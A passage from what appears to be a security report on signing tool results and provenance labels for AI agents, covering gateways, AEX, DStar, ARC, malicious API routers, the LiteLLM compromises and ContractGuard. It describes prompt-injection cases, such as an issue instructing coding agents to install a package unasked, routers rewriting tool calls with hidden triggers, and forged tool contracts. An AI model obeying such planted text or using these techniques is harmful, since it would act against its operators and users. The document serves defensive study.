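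Mutual TLS directly from the contractor's host to the project's gateway would work equally well for this decision, because it bypasses the ticketing service. The project would have to accept outside connections to its gateway, and the contractor would have to act on the label when it arrives or store it somewhere safe. The contractor would also have no evidence to show an auditor.

### A second gateway

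The contractor may put its own gateway in front of the coding agent to log calls and remove passwords. The summary then passes through two gateways, and the contractor's host connects only to the nearer one.

If the contractor runs that gateway, the contractor's host already relies on it. The contractor's gateway can receive the label from the project's gateway over mutual TLS and pass it on. A signature would add nothing unless some other component carried the summary between the two gateways.

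A signature adds security if an outside company runs the second gateway as a service. Mutual TLS lets the outside gateway verify that the label came from the project, but the contractor's host sees only what the outside gateway passes on. An attacker who controls that gateway could change the label or move it to other text. The project's gateway should therefore sign the result, and the contractor's host should verify the signature. Mutual TLS from the host to the project's gateway would protect the label equally well, but it would bypass the service that the contractor hired to inspect its traffic. With a signature, the outside gateway can still read and block results but can't alter them undetected.

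Sometimes the outside gateway has good reason to alter a tool result, for example to remove a password. Any change breaks the project's signature, so the host needs another way to tell an agreed change from tampering.

### A workflow that stores the label

The contractor might not act on the summary right away. Its workflow software saves the summary and its metadata in a database. That night a scheduler picks up the task, and a client program passes both to the coding agent.

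Client programs already pass metadata to agents. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* describes how they do this in the Agent Client Protocol, which connects clients such as code editors to coding agents. The protocol's `_meta` field accepts any key with any value, and clients use it to match up records, for instance by passing on a request identifier. The convention reserves three names for tracing tools but includes no signature. A provenance label in this field would reach the agent, but any program along the way could rewrite it.

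Here too the project's gateway would sign the summary when it sends it. The contractor's host would verify the signature immediately before the coding agent acts. The database, scheduler and client program would only have to keep the text, label and signature together. None of them could change the label or attach it to another summary without the host detecting it. Replay is harder to handle than on a live connection, because delays of several hours are normal and a five-minute limit would reject legitimate messages.

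Mutual TLS can't protect a label in a database after the connection has closed. The host could instead contact the project's gateway again over mutual TLS just before acting. The gateway would need to return the text as well as the label, since an attacker could otherwise replace the stored identifier with that of a maintainer's comment. This would protect the label as effectively as a signature does, and the gateway can also return the current grade. If a maintainer marked the issue as malicious overnight, the contractor would find out, while a signature on the old grade would still verify. But the gateway has to be reachable at that moment and has to keep its old results.

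*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), an individual's draft, extends a signed record of what an agent did. The record's producer can add a claim that the agent's decision used no quarantined memory, meaning stored content from sources other than the user. It can also add a hash that commits to the memory's state at the time. A verifier with access to the memory's provenance records uses them to check the claim. Without that access, the verifier must treat the claim as information only, even though the signature covers it.

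None of these checks reveals a message that never arrives. Suppose the project sends a second message to warn that the helper package is malicious, and an attacker in the ticketing service deletes it. The signature on the first message still verifies. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem in billing, where a broker passes an agent's requests to a model provider and might leave some of them off its bill. Both sides sign each handoff, and either can keep a copy and give it directly to an auditor, who can then spot the missing request. This works only if someone kept and submitted a copy, so it would help the contractor discover the missing warning later but wouldn't stop the installation that night.

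### How AEX records changes along the way

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish agreed changes from tampering. AEX is an extension for the web interfaces through which programs use language models. Like MCP, those interfaces exchange JSON messages that gateways may read and rewrite.

AEX adds one signed object, `attestation`, to the top level of a response and leaves the rest unchanged. AEX defines no field for provenance labels, but if a gateway put a label elsewhere in the response, the signature would cover it along with the text.

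In the simplest case, where nobody changes the message on the way, AEX works like this:

1. The client adds an `attestation` field to its request. It can include a nonce and mark the attestation as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned response.
2. The issuer, which is the party that will sign, computes a hash of the request. This is the request commitment.
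3. The issuer computes a hash of the complete response, leaving out the `attestation` field. This is the output commitment.
4. The issuer signs an object that contains both commitments, the issuer's identity and the nonce, if there is one.
5. The client recomputes both hashes from the request it sent and the response it received. It compares them with the signed values, verifies the signature and checks that the issuer is one it trusts.

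The two commitments are, in slightly simplified form:

request commitment = SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ JCS(R, B, N))

output commitment = SHA-256("AEX-RESP-V1" ‖ JCS(O))

R is the request, N is the nonce and O is the response. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) is a standard way of writing JSON as bytes, so a change in spacing or field order doesn't break the signature. The text at the start of each hash input prevents anyone from passing off a request commitment as an output commitment.

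B is the client's choice of which parts of the request to protect. The client can protect the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. The last option also records which of the named fields were absent, so an intermediary can't add one of them without detection.

Signing the two commitments together ties the response to the request. If the contractor's host asks for the summary of the outsider's issue, an attacker can't answer with a signed response to a different request. A signature on the response alone would not prevent that.

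Changes to the output require further signatures. Suppose the project's gateway signs a response whose output commitment is h₀, and the outside gateway then removes a password. The new text has a different commitment, h₁. The outside gateway signs a receipt that names h₀ as the input, h₁ as the output and "redact-passwords" as the policy it applied. A further intermediary would add a receipt from h₁ to h₂:

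h₀ → h₁ → h₂ → … → hₙ

The last issuer checks the earlier signatures and includes them in the final attestation. The client then verifies that the original issuer signed h₀, that each receipt starts where the one before it ended, and that hₙ matches the response it received. If an attacker changes the text without signing a receipt, or signs one with a key the client doesn't trust, the check fails.

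AEX keeps a similar chain for changes to the request, such as a gateway filling in default settings. Every step must use the client's original nonce and choice of protected fields, so no intermediary can weaken that protection.

The client usually sees only hashes of a response's earlier versions, so it can tell that the outside gateway signed for a change, but not whether the gateway did anything besides remove the password. Guan acknowledges that a valid chain does not prove a change was "semantically correct, reasonable, or minimal". This is a serious limit for provenance labels, because the outside gateway could change "untrusted" to "trusted" while removing the password, and the chain would still verify. The receipts have no field for the earlier label. For the host to detect such a change, the project would have to put its original label, in readable form, in the part it signs.

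According to Guan, a valid AEX attestation also doesn't show whether the response is true, which model produced it, or whether the provider added hidden instructions or documents. It doesn't protect against a dishonest issuer or a client's decision to trust the wrong one.

Responses that arrive in pieces need extra care. AEX numbers and hashes each piece, then combines the hashes one by one:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

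Hᵢ is the hash of piece i, and the chain starts from the request commitment. Dropping, adding or reordering a piece changes the chain's final value. The issuer can also sign checkpoints, which let the client verify the first part of the stream before the rest arrives, but AEX forbids them once an intermediary has altered the output. A client that receives a redacted stream must therefore wait for the final signature, and an agent that starts work earlier is acting on unverified text.

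Guan built a prototype with a gateway, two proxies and a simulated model provider, all on one machine. It passed all 60 automated tests. All 100 timed runs verified successfully, and the gateway's median checking time ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. These results show that software can carry out the steps quickly, but Guan did not test AEX with real providers or across separately written implementations.

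### When an agent rewrites the result

A summary changes far more of the text than a redaction does. The triage agent's two-line summary may contain none of the issue's original bytes, so the gateway's signature on the issue can't cover it, and someone has to sign the summary separately.

The new issuer combines the labels of everything the agent has read, attaches the combined label to the summary and signs the two together. The issuer should be the component that tracked those labels, which is the project's gateway in the running example. If the model could set the label, a planted instruction could make it label the summary "trusted".

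When the contractor verifies this signature, it relies on the project having labelled every input, combined the labels correctly and applied the result to this summary. In GitHub's system, for instance, web pages can reach the agent through the firewall without a label. If such a page influenced a summary and the gateway didn't account for it, the gateway could mistakenly sign the summary as "trusted".

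The project could let the contractor check part of this by enclosing the original issue with its own signed label. If the issue is labeled "untrusted" and the summary is labeled "trusted", the contractor has found an error. But the contractor sees only the inputs the project chose to enclose, so the check can't show that the list of inputs is complete.

AEX receipts don't solve the problem either. Each receipt links one earlier output to one later output within a single request. A triage agent may read an issue, three comments and a design note through separate calls before it writes a summary. A receipt for that summary would have to list all those inputs and their labels, and the contractor would still depend on the project to list them honestly.

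A contractor that doubts the project's methods can treat every summary from outside as untrusted and have a person approve the resulting changes. It then needs neither the label nor the signature. Signing is useful only if the contractor is willing to let summaries labelled "trusted" through with less scrutiny, which it should do only if it trusts how the project derives its labels.

### Labels between machines in DStar

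Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem well before AI agents. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) presents DStar, a system that carries information-flow labels between machines whose owners don't fully trust each other. The paper's main example is a payroll website that uses untrusted code to prepare tax forms. The code has to read each employee's data but must not send it to anyone else, even if the web server, the code and the database run on separate machines.

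A DStar label is a set of categories. Secrecy categories restrict who may receive a message, and integrity categories restrict who may have sent it. Each machine runs an exporter, the only program on it that sends and receives DStar messages over the network. Leaving aside special privileges to override a category, a process S can send a message M to a process R only if:

L(S) ⊑ L(M) ⊑ L(R)

The symbol ⊑ means "can flow to". L₁ ⊑ L₂ holds if L₁ contains every integrity category in L₂ and L₂ contains every secrecy category in L₁. The sender's machine enforces the left half of the rule and the receiver's machine enforces the right half. Neither machine can inspect the other, so each exporter needs a reason to trust the exporter on the other machine.

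Signed certificates provide that reason. Each category's name includes the public key of the exporter that created it. That exporter can sign a certificate that delegates trust in the category to another exporter until a set date, and the second exporter can delegate it further. A message carries the certificates its recipient needs to follow the chain back to the category's creator without consulting a central authority.

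DStar encrypts messages and protects them with a MAC rather than signing them. Its signatures are on certificates, which specify the categories each exporter may handle and the exporter's current network address.

In the running example, the project could create an integrity category called "maintainer-reviewed" and sign a certificate that lets its gateway use the category. The contractor's exporter would check the certificate, which would be enough for thousands of messages, each protected by a MAC. A summary of the outsider's issue would lack the category, so an attacker would gain nothing by stripping its label.

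This arrangement works when the two exporters communicate directly. If another machine relays the message, that machine becomes the sender on the next connection, and its exporter needs its own certificate for the category. DStar therefore requires trust in every machine that relays a "maintainer-reviewed" message, whereas an untrusted machine can carry a message that is itself signed. DStar's design supports using mutual TLS between two gateways, backed by a signed statement of what each gateway may vouch for, but it is less useful as a guide when a label passes through a ticketing service.

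An exporter also cannot inspect how a remote machine enforces labels. Zeldovich and colleagues built DStar for two research operating systems that track labels themselves, and for Linux, where all the software on the machine has to be trustworthy. The contractor would be just as unsure how the project's agent host enforces labels.

### Email's Authenticated Received Chain

Email offers a larger test, because messages often pass through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. A receiving server normally checks a message's origin in two ways. SPF compares the sending server's address with a list that the sender's domain publishes. DKIM verifies the domain's signature on the message. A third standard, DMARC, requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain shown in the "From" line.

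Forwarding an email can break both SPF and DKIM. A mailing list sends the message from its own server, so SPF fails. If the list also adds a footer, the DKIM signature no longer matches the text. A genuine message then looks like a forgery, even if the list's server verified it on arrival.

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) lets the mailing list's server sign the results of its checks on a message. The IETF published it as an experimental standard, RFC 8617, in July 2019. *The ARC Protocol* (Andersen, 2019) lists communicating these results "across Trust Boundaries" as one of ARC's uses. Each participating server adds three headers. One records the results of the server's checks, another signs the message as the server sends it on, and the third seals the ARC headers added so far. The final recipient can verify the chain and see that the message passed its checks before the footer broke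 the signature.

ARC's cryptography worked, but recipients still had to decide which servers to trust, because an attacker can run a mail server that adds valid ARC headers to a forged message. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) concludes that ARC needed a reputation system covering potentially thousands of intermediaries, and that nobody built one. Early adopters kept lists of approved servers instead. These lists were useful between known partners but did not scale to the open internet, and they gave attackers a reason to break into or imitate an approved server.

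ARC also records that a server handled a message, but not what the server changed. Even with a fully valid chain, a recipient can't tell whether a server added a footer or a malicious link. AEX receipts improve on this a little by naming the policy behind each change, but the client still has to trust the intermediary's account of what it did.

Some of the evidence favours signing inside the boundary. According to Adams and Levine, the effective early uses of ARC were within single organisations and tightly controlled data centres, where operators used it to detect unexpected changes between their own servers. Those operators already trusted the signers, so they could act on a valid signature alone. Under the middle position, most of the value of signing lies in exchanges between strangers, but there a recipient with a valid signature still faced the harder decision of whether to trust the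 signer.

People involved in ARC disagree about how well it has done. Seth Blank (2026), who co-wrote ARC, reported in January having seen evidence of strong adoption. By February, Blank had become more comfortable with retiring ARC before a successor was ready, according to a message quoted in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* (Brotman, 2026).

The IETF has not yet retired ARC. Its DMARC working group set a deadline of November 30, 2026 to request "Historic" status for ARC, according to the history page in IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*. On November 14 the group's chair proposed dropping the draft by Adams and Levine and returning to the question once DKIM2, the planned successor to DKIM, is finished, according to Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026). Suped, which sells email monitoring, reported on November 22 that ARC's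 specification, RFC 8617, was still experimental and that comments on the proposal would stay open until the end of the month. The DKIM2 draft would record what each intermediary changed and add protection against replay, but it would not determine which intermediaries deserve trust.

Signed provenance labels are more useful when the recipient has few issuers to judge. The contractor has only one project to assess, so it can obtain the project's public key directly, ask how the project grades issues and stop accepting its labels if they prove unreliable. An agent that accepts signed labels from any public MCP server would have to judge organisations its operator has never dealt with, and a signature would be little help in doing so.

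## Who could alter a result without being able to sign it

A signature on a tool result improves security only against an attacker who can change a signed result or send the agent host a made-up one, but can't use the signing key or make the host skip the signature check. If nobody who might attack an operator's system fits that description, relying on the gateway alone is the right choice. Otherwise, the operator needs a signature or an equivalent protection.

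### Six positions for an attacker

Suppose the project in the running example now puts its labelled results in a message queue, and the triage agent's host collects them from there. Other programs (workloads) run on the same internal network. The table shows which attackers each protection would stop.

The gateway signs the text and the label together, while the tool server signs only the text. The table holds if the host rejects any result without a valid signature and recognises repeated results.

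| Attacker's position | Does TLS stop the attack? | Does a gateway signature? | Does a tool-server signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's data source, such as an issue's author | No | No | No |
| The tool server | No | No | No |
| The gateway | No | No | It exposes changed text but not a false label |
| A proxy or queue after the gateway | No, because TLS ends there | Yes | It exposes changed text but not a changed label |
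| Another workload that can reach the host directly | Only if the host checks the sender's certificate | Yes | It exposes made-up text but not a false label on genuine text |
| The agent host | No | No | No |

An honest server and gateway will sign a malicious issue unchanged. A dishonest tool server can also sign false data with its own key, and the gateway normally has no second copy to compare it with.

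An attacker in the gateway can use the gateway's key but not the tool server's, so the server's signature still protects the text.

The queue is in the same position as the cache in the earlier example, where a gateway signature exposes a changed label.

Whether another workload can forge a result depends on who opens the connection. In an ordinary MCP exchange, the host opens it and can check the gateway's certificate, so another workload can't answer in the gateway's place. Some hosts also accept results later over a connection the sender opens, for example when a slow tool finishes. Ordinary TLS then proves the host's identity to the sender but not the sender's to the host, so the host needs mutual TLS or a signature to reject a forged result.

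A gateway signature therefore helps in only two of the six positions, both after the gateway. The case for signing inside one boundary depends on whether attackers reach those two positions in practice.

### Malicious routers between agents and models

The best measurements of tampering come from a neighbouring connection, between the agent host and the model. Many agents reach models through an API router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router ends the client's TLS connection and opens a separate one to the provider. It can therefore read and rewrite everything that passes through it, including tool inputs and outputs, much as the queue can.

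In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they ran a sandboxed coding agent through each router, executed every returned tool call and watched for suspicious network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

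| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) | Would the model provider's signature have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 | Yes, if the client checked it |
| Led to use of an Amazon cloud credential that the researchers had planted | 0 | 17 | No |
| Drained a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 | No |

Two of the nine injecting routers hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only sessions that ran tool calls without asking the user, and only on Rust or Go projects. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so nine is a minimum. The sample also came mostly from a cheap resale market and left out corporate deployments, so the rate of about 2% is weak evidence of how likely a company's own proxy is to be malicious.

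A signature from the router would not have helped, because the router was the attacker. Liu and colleagues propose that the model provider sign each response, covering the model's identity, the tool's name and arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a nonce from the client. The client would verify all this before running the tool, which would expose a rewritten call no matter how many routers had handled it. Crosley relays an example with four routers in a row, where the client had chosen only the first. In April, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and MCP had no deployed mechanism for signing them.

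Signing could not have protected the credentials, since the routers read them in the client's requests. Mutual TLS would not have detected the rewriting, because it only confirms that the client has reached the router it chose.

The researchers also showed that honest users can use an untrustworthy router without knowing it. They set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 401 of those were already running tool calls without approval. Anyone controlling the decoys could have changed the commands.

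Inspecting tool calls on arrival is a weak substitute for a signature. In the researchers' own synthetic tests, a filter that allowed only approved domains and packages blocked every ordinary injection and raised false alarms on 1.0% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time.

The study shows that tampering intermediaries exist, but it doesn't directly support signing tool results. The triage agent's host could verify the gateway's signature on an issue and then send the issue to the model through a malicious router, which could change the text before the model read it. The model can't check the signature. If the issue was labelled "untrusted", the host's policy would still restrict what the agent did next. But if the router added an instruction to a result labelled "trusted", or invented a tool call in a trusted session, the policy might allow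 the resulting action. An operator that signs every tool result still needs a trustworthy route to the model or separate protection for that route, such as the hardware-protected router that Xie and colleagues propose.

### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies run to reach many providers' models through one interface. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how LiteLLM can also act as an MCP gateway and demonstrates that an attacker who controls it can rewrite what reaches an agent. Attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026.

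In March, someone uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code in both versions was in the gateway program itself and appeared to steal passwords, cloud credentials and environment variables. LiteLLM suspected that the attacker used publishing credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the incident to dependency confusion, which tricks software into installing an attacker's package in place of the intended one.

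Under either explanation, the attacker's code ran inside the gateway, where a gateway signature gives no protection. That code could also steal a MAC key stored in an environment variable, as it is in Microsoft's sample code.

The October attack took longer to prepare. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it step by step:

1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running agents. Staff removed the file but didn't revoke the key.
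2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter that system and took a GitHub token with the access rights of the organisation's owner.
3. The attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's private repositories to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to point the release system at a malicious repository but couldn't get the change approved, so used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
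5. On October 21, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version.

Cornelißen (2026) also reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the official pipeline signed the release. The attacker used stolen tokens to make the pipeline sign it, and so did not need to steal the signing key.

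LiteLLM had started signing its container images after the March attack, in which the attacker bypassed the pipeline and uploaded packages directly. Users can detect that kind of upload by checking for the pipeline's signature. The signature didn't help in October, when the malicious code went through the pipeline. LiteLLM was signing software rather than tool results, but a signature on either helps only if the attacker can't *use* the key, which is a stricter requirement than being unable to copy it.

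LiteLLM normally required a release to be approved from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. An operator that moves its signing key to a separate service should therefore also protect the accounts that can change who may request a signature.

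The security company Wiz estimated that people downloaded the October package about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). When Martin wrote, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes malware that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. It stole login keys, cloud credentials and the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. It could also download and run new code every hour. The malware could have copied a signing key stored on the gateway, but not one held by a separate signing service.

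A tool server's signature would have been more useful, because an uninfected agent host could have used it to detect altered text. But if the host's machine had also installed LiteLLM, the attacker could have disabled the check. That could easily happen, because agent frameworks and MCP servers sometimes install LiteLLM automatically as a dependency.

Attackers can also take over a gateway through weak login settings or software flaws, without a malicious release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways scanned on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed a flaw in LiteLLM's MCP features as already being exploited (Vaughan, 2026). Wiz also recorded live attacks on decoy LiteLLM and MCP servers (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks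 Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026). An intruder who takes over a gateway in any of these ways can get false results signed along with the genuine ones.

These incidents are good evidence that attackers take over gateways, and they weaken the case for relying on a gateway alone. They favour a signature from the tool server, or from a labelling service that works out the label itself, because an attacker in the gateway controls neither. They don't strengthen the case for having the gateway sign its results. The accounts of the two malicious releases describe stolen credentials rather than altered tool results, although the October malware could have downloaded code to alter results.

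### Google's signed identity headers

Evidence about the two positions after the gateway comes from an older product, Google's Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP), which controls who can reach a company's web application. Sachs (2017), an engineering manager at Google, explains that this check runs inside Google's own hosting and load-balancing systems. IAP then passes the user's identity to the application both in a pair of plain headers, which contain the user's email address and ID, and in a signed token in a header called `x-goog-iap-jwt-assertion`.

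The plain headers are safe as long as every request goes through IAP, which removes any copies that the user's own software has added. If someone gets around IAP, they can write whatever they like in those headers. Google Cloud's *Securing your app with signed headers* lists three failures that the signed token protects against:

- Someone accidentally disables IAP.
- Someone misconfigures the firewall, so that outside traffic can reach the application directly.
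- Someone inside the same cloud project accesses the application without permission.

The third case is an attacker in another workload. The first two are mistakes, but they open the same route. In all three cases, the application rejects the request because it lacks a valid token.

An agent host could apply the same rule to tool results. With SAMOS, for example, a user can bypass the gateway by adding a tool server directly to the configuration file. A host that required the gateway's signature would reject that server's results. The host could also exclude the server without using signed results, by connecting only to a server that presents the gateway's certificate.

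The application checks the token's signature against Google's public keys and checks that IAP issued the token and that it hasn't expired. It also checks that the token names this application, so an attacker can't reuse one meant for a different application. Tokens last about ten minutes at most, with a small allowance for differences between clocks.

The token identifies the user but includes no hash of the request, so anyone who obtained a valid token could attach it to a different request until it expired. A provenance label needs tighter protection, because an attacker could move a label to other content if its signature didn't cover a hash of the original.

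Google's automated health checks, which test whether an application is running, carry no token, so Google tells developers to exempt one non-sensitive web address from the token check. Such exemptions are riskier for an agent host. If it accepts unsigned results from even one low-risk tool, an attacker can send an instruction in that tool's name, and it will enter the same context as everything else. The host could make the exemption safer by always labelling such results "untrusted".

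Google also lets developers request an invalid token to test whether their application rejects it. This test is worth copying because a faulty check that accepts every signature still passes genuine results, so it looks normal in daily use.

### Closing the bypass route

The alternative to signing is to let only the gateway reach the host. *IAM Authentication*, by the gateway vendor Zuplo, calls it critical that a backend accept only traffic from its gateway. *Use Identity Aware Proxy (IAP) to Ensure Only Traffic From Google IP*, a cloud-settings rule by the security vendor Spectral, recommends combining IAP's permissions with a firewall that admits only specified Google addresses.

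The two approaches fail in different ways:

| What happens | Route closed, results unsigned | Route open, signatures required |
|---|---|---|
| Another workload sends a made-up result | The firewall blocks it | The host rejects it |
| Another workload attacks a bug in the host's network software | The firewall blocks it | The attack reaches the host |
| Someone opens the firewall by mistake | The host accepts made-up results | The host still rejects them |
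| A programming error makes the host skip its signature check | The firewall still blocks other workloads | The host accepts made-up results |
| An attacker in the queue changes a label | The host accepts the change | The host rejects the result |

Closing the route is the better first step for an operator that controls its own network. It protects the host from every kind of unwanted traffic and needs no signing keys. But a mistake in the firewall causes no visible fault, so the operator may not notice it for months. Google treats the signed token as a second layer of protection against such mistakes, but still tells developers to use it for every type of application.

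A firewall can't replace a signature where a queue or cache handles the results, because the firewall has to let that component's traffic through. The operator can remove the component and connect the gateway directly to the host. Otherwise, the results need a signature or a MAC.

A MAC works as well as a signature when the gateway serves only one agent host. But if 20 hosts share one MAC key, a prompt injection that lets an attacker run code on any of them may expose the key, and the attacker can then forge results for the other 19. The gateway could prevent this by sharing a different key with each host, or by signing with a private key that none of them holds.

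## What a valid signature says about the content

Suppose nobody can alter a signed result undetected. The contractor's host still has to decide what a valid signature allows it to assume. Four claims are easy to confuse:

- Origin: these bytes came from this issuer.
- Assignment: the issuer gave them this label.
- Correctness: the label is right.
- Safety: the content is safe to act on.

A signature supports the claims of origin and assignment if the key is secure and the signature covers the text and the label together. It is not evidence that the content is correct or safe, so for that the host depends on its own policy and on how well the issuer grades its sources.

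In the running example, suppose the outsider adds a line to the issue telling any coding agent that reads it to install the helper package without asking anyone. GitHub's tool server, working as intended, signs exactly what the outsider wrote. The project's gateway correctly labels the issue "untrusted" and signs the text and label together. Both signatures verify, but the text still contains the planted instruction. Only a policy that acts on the label can stop the installation.

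The gateway's signature would verify equally well in each of these cases:

| Signed result | Origin and assignment true? | Label correct? | Safe to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider's issue, labelled "untrusted" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another stranger's accurate bug report, labelled "untrusted" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A maintainer's old advice to install a library version that has a security hole, labelled "trusted" | Yes | Yes | No |
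| A comment that an attacker posted from a maintainer's account, labelled "trusted" | Yes | No | No |

An honest server is unlikely to remove a planted instruction. According to *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), current MCP servers lack defences designed against indirect prompt injection. Some tools resist it anyway, often because of what they return. For example, a tool that reduces a web page to a count or a status code can't pass on planted text.

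Signed requests have the same limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes AttestMCP, a defence that puts an HMAC on each tool call. A call that results from a planted instruction gets a valid HMAC like any other. AttestMCP therefore also checks each call against a table of what the session may do, and only that check can block an unwanted call.

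### ContractGuard: signed descriptions of tools

*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), a study of tool descriptions, offers the clearest measurement of what a signature contributes. It examines Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), a defence that hides dangerous tools from the agent so that it can't call them, even if it obeys every planted instruction.

RACG decides what to hide by reading each tool's contract, which lists:

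- its preconditions (R), the facts that must hold before the tool can run
- its effects (E), the facts that hold afterwards
- its risk level (ρ)
- the authorisations it needs (α).

A tool can run when R ⊆ s, where s is the set of facts that hold now. It is authorised when ρ is low or α ⊆ s. RACG looks for the lowest-cost sequence of tools that leads from s to the user's goal and shows the agent only its first tool, unless that tool is high-risk and unauthorised.

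RACG relies on the contract much as the contractor's host relies on a provenance label. Iyer and Babu tested what happens when the contract is false. Their attacker can edit contracts, or make a tool return something its contract doesn't declare, but can't forge a trusted signature. The attacker succeeds if the agent calls a high-risk tool that accurate contracts would have kept hidden.

Their defence, ContractGuard, checks contracts before RACG reads them and checks tools again when they run. It has three layers:

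1. Signed provenance. If a contract's signer isn't trusted, ContractGuard replaces the contract with an approved reference copy, or drops the tool if there is no copy.
2. Typed contract attestation. ContractGuard compares all four fields with the reference copy and restores any that differ.
3. Runtime effect verification. After a tool runs, ContractGuard discards any effect the contract didn't declare, before it can influence the next decision.

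The table shows how often each attack succeeded as Iyer and Babu added the layers:

| Attack | No defence | Signer check | Plus comparison with reference | Plus runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forgery: a dangerous tool's contract claims that the tool reaches the goal in one step | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Signed over-claim: a correctly signed contract declares an authorisation that the tool has no right to grant | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
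| Effect divergence: the contract is clean, but the running tool returns an undeclared authorisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Over-claim and divergence together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lower risk level only, for a tool that doesn't help reach the goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Checking the signer stopped only the shortcut forgery. Stopping the over-claim required a comparison with a previously approved copy, and stopping the divergence required checking the tool's behaviour.

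The benchmark may understate what a real signature can do. Iyer and Babu assumed a signing system but didn't build one, and their first layer checks only who the signer is, so an attacker in their tests could keep a trusted signer's name on a contract while deleting the authorisations it required. A real signature over the whole contract would expose that edit, but not an over-claim that the trusted signer had approved. The reference copy needs protection too, because an attacker who replaces it can make ContractGuard "restore" false values.

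Iyer and Babu also tried every combination of changes in their model, 256 for each of eight high-risk tools. With fewer than three layers of defence, the attacker found a successful combination for seven of the tools. With all three layers, no combination succeeded. Reaching the eighth tool, a funds transfer, didn't count as an attack because the user could legitimately authorise it. In trials with six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, shortcut forgery always succeeded without ContractGuard and never succeeded with the full version.

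### Why false effects do more damage than a false risk level

Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email. Sending email doesn't help produce one, so RACG excludes the `send_email` tool without checking its risk level. An attacker who changes that level from high to low therefore gains nothing. But if the attacker edits the contract to list `send_email` as able to run immediately and produce the summary, the tool becomes RACG's preferred route to the goal. RACG then shows it to the agent, and a planted instruction can get the agent to call it.

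Iyer and Babu conclude that forging effects is strictly more dangerous than changing the risk level, but their figures support this only when preconditions are forged too. With no defence in place, forging both effects and preconditions succeeded in every trial, while forging either one alone never did. Changing only the risk level succeeded in 25% of trials across the eight tools, since it can work when the tool is already on the best-scoring route. Raising RACG's penalty for risky tools didn't stop shortcut forgery at any setting they tried. An operator who signed only the risk levels would therefore leave the fields most useful to an attacker unprotected.

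ContractGuard rejected no honest contracts and didn't reduce task success, but the benchmark is a symbolic model that doesn't measure delays. The runtime check also happens after the tool has run, so it can stop an undeclared authorisation from enabling further calls but can't undo an action the tool has already taken, such as sending an email.

### mcp-attested: admitting a server

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes mcp-attested, which uses a signature to decide whether an agent host may use an MCP server at all. Metere works for Enclawed, which ships the mechanism in its agent software.

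The server publishes a short document called a clearance assertion. The signature covers the server's identity, publisher and version, the sensitivity level it is cleared to handle, a statement that it is an MCP server, and the name of the signing key. It can also cover a list of web hosts where the assertion is valid. Before each call, the agent host checks that:

1. the document describes an MCP server and has a signature
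2. the signing key is on the host's own list, hasn't expired and may vouch for the claimed level
3. the signature verifies
4. the level is high enough for the call
5. the server's address is on the signed list, if there is one.

A failed check blocks the connection in strict mode and produces a warning in open mode. The host also keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. Enclawed's Gmail connection, for example, permits searching and drafting but refuses a tool called `delete_everything`, even if the server advertises it.

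Metere's hand-written tests included 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid assertions, and the host rejected them all. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then generated 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged assertions, and the host admitted none of them.

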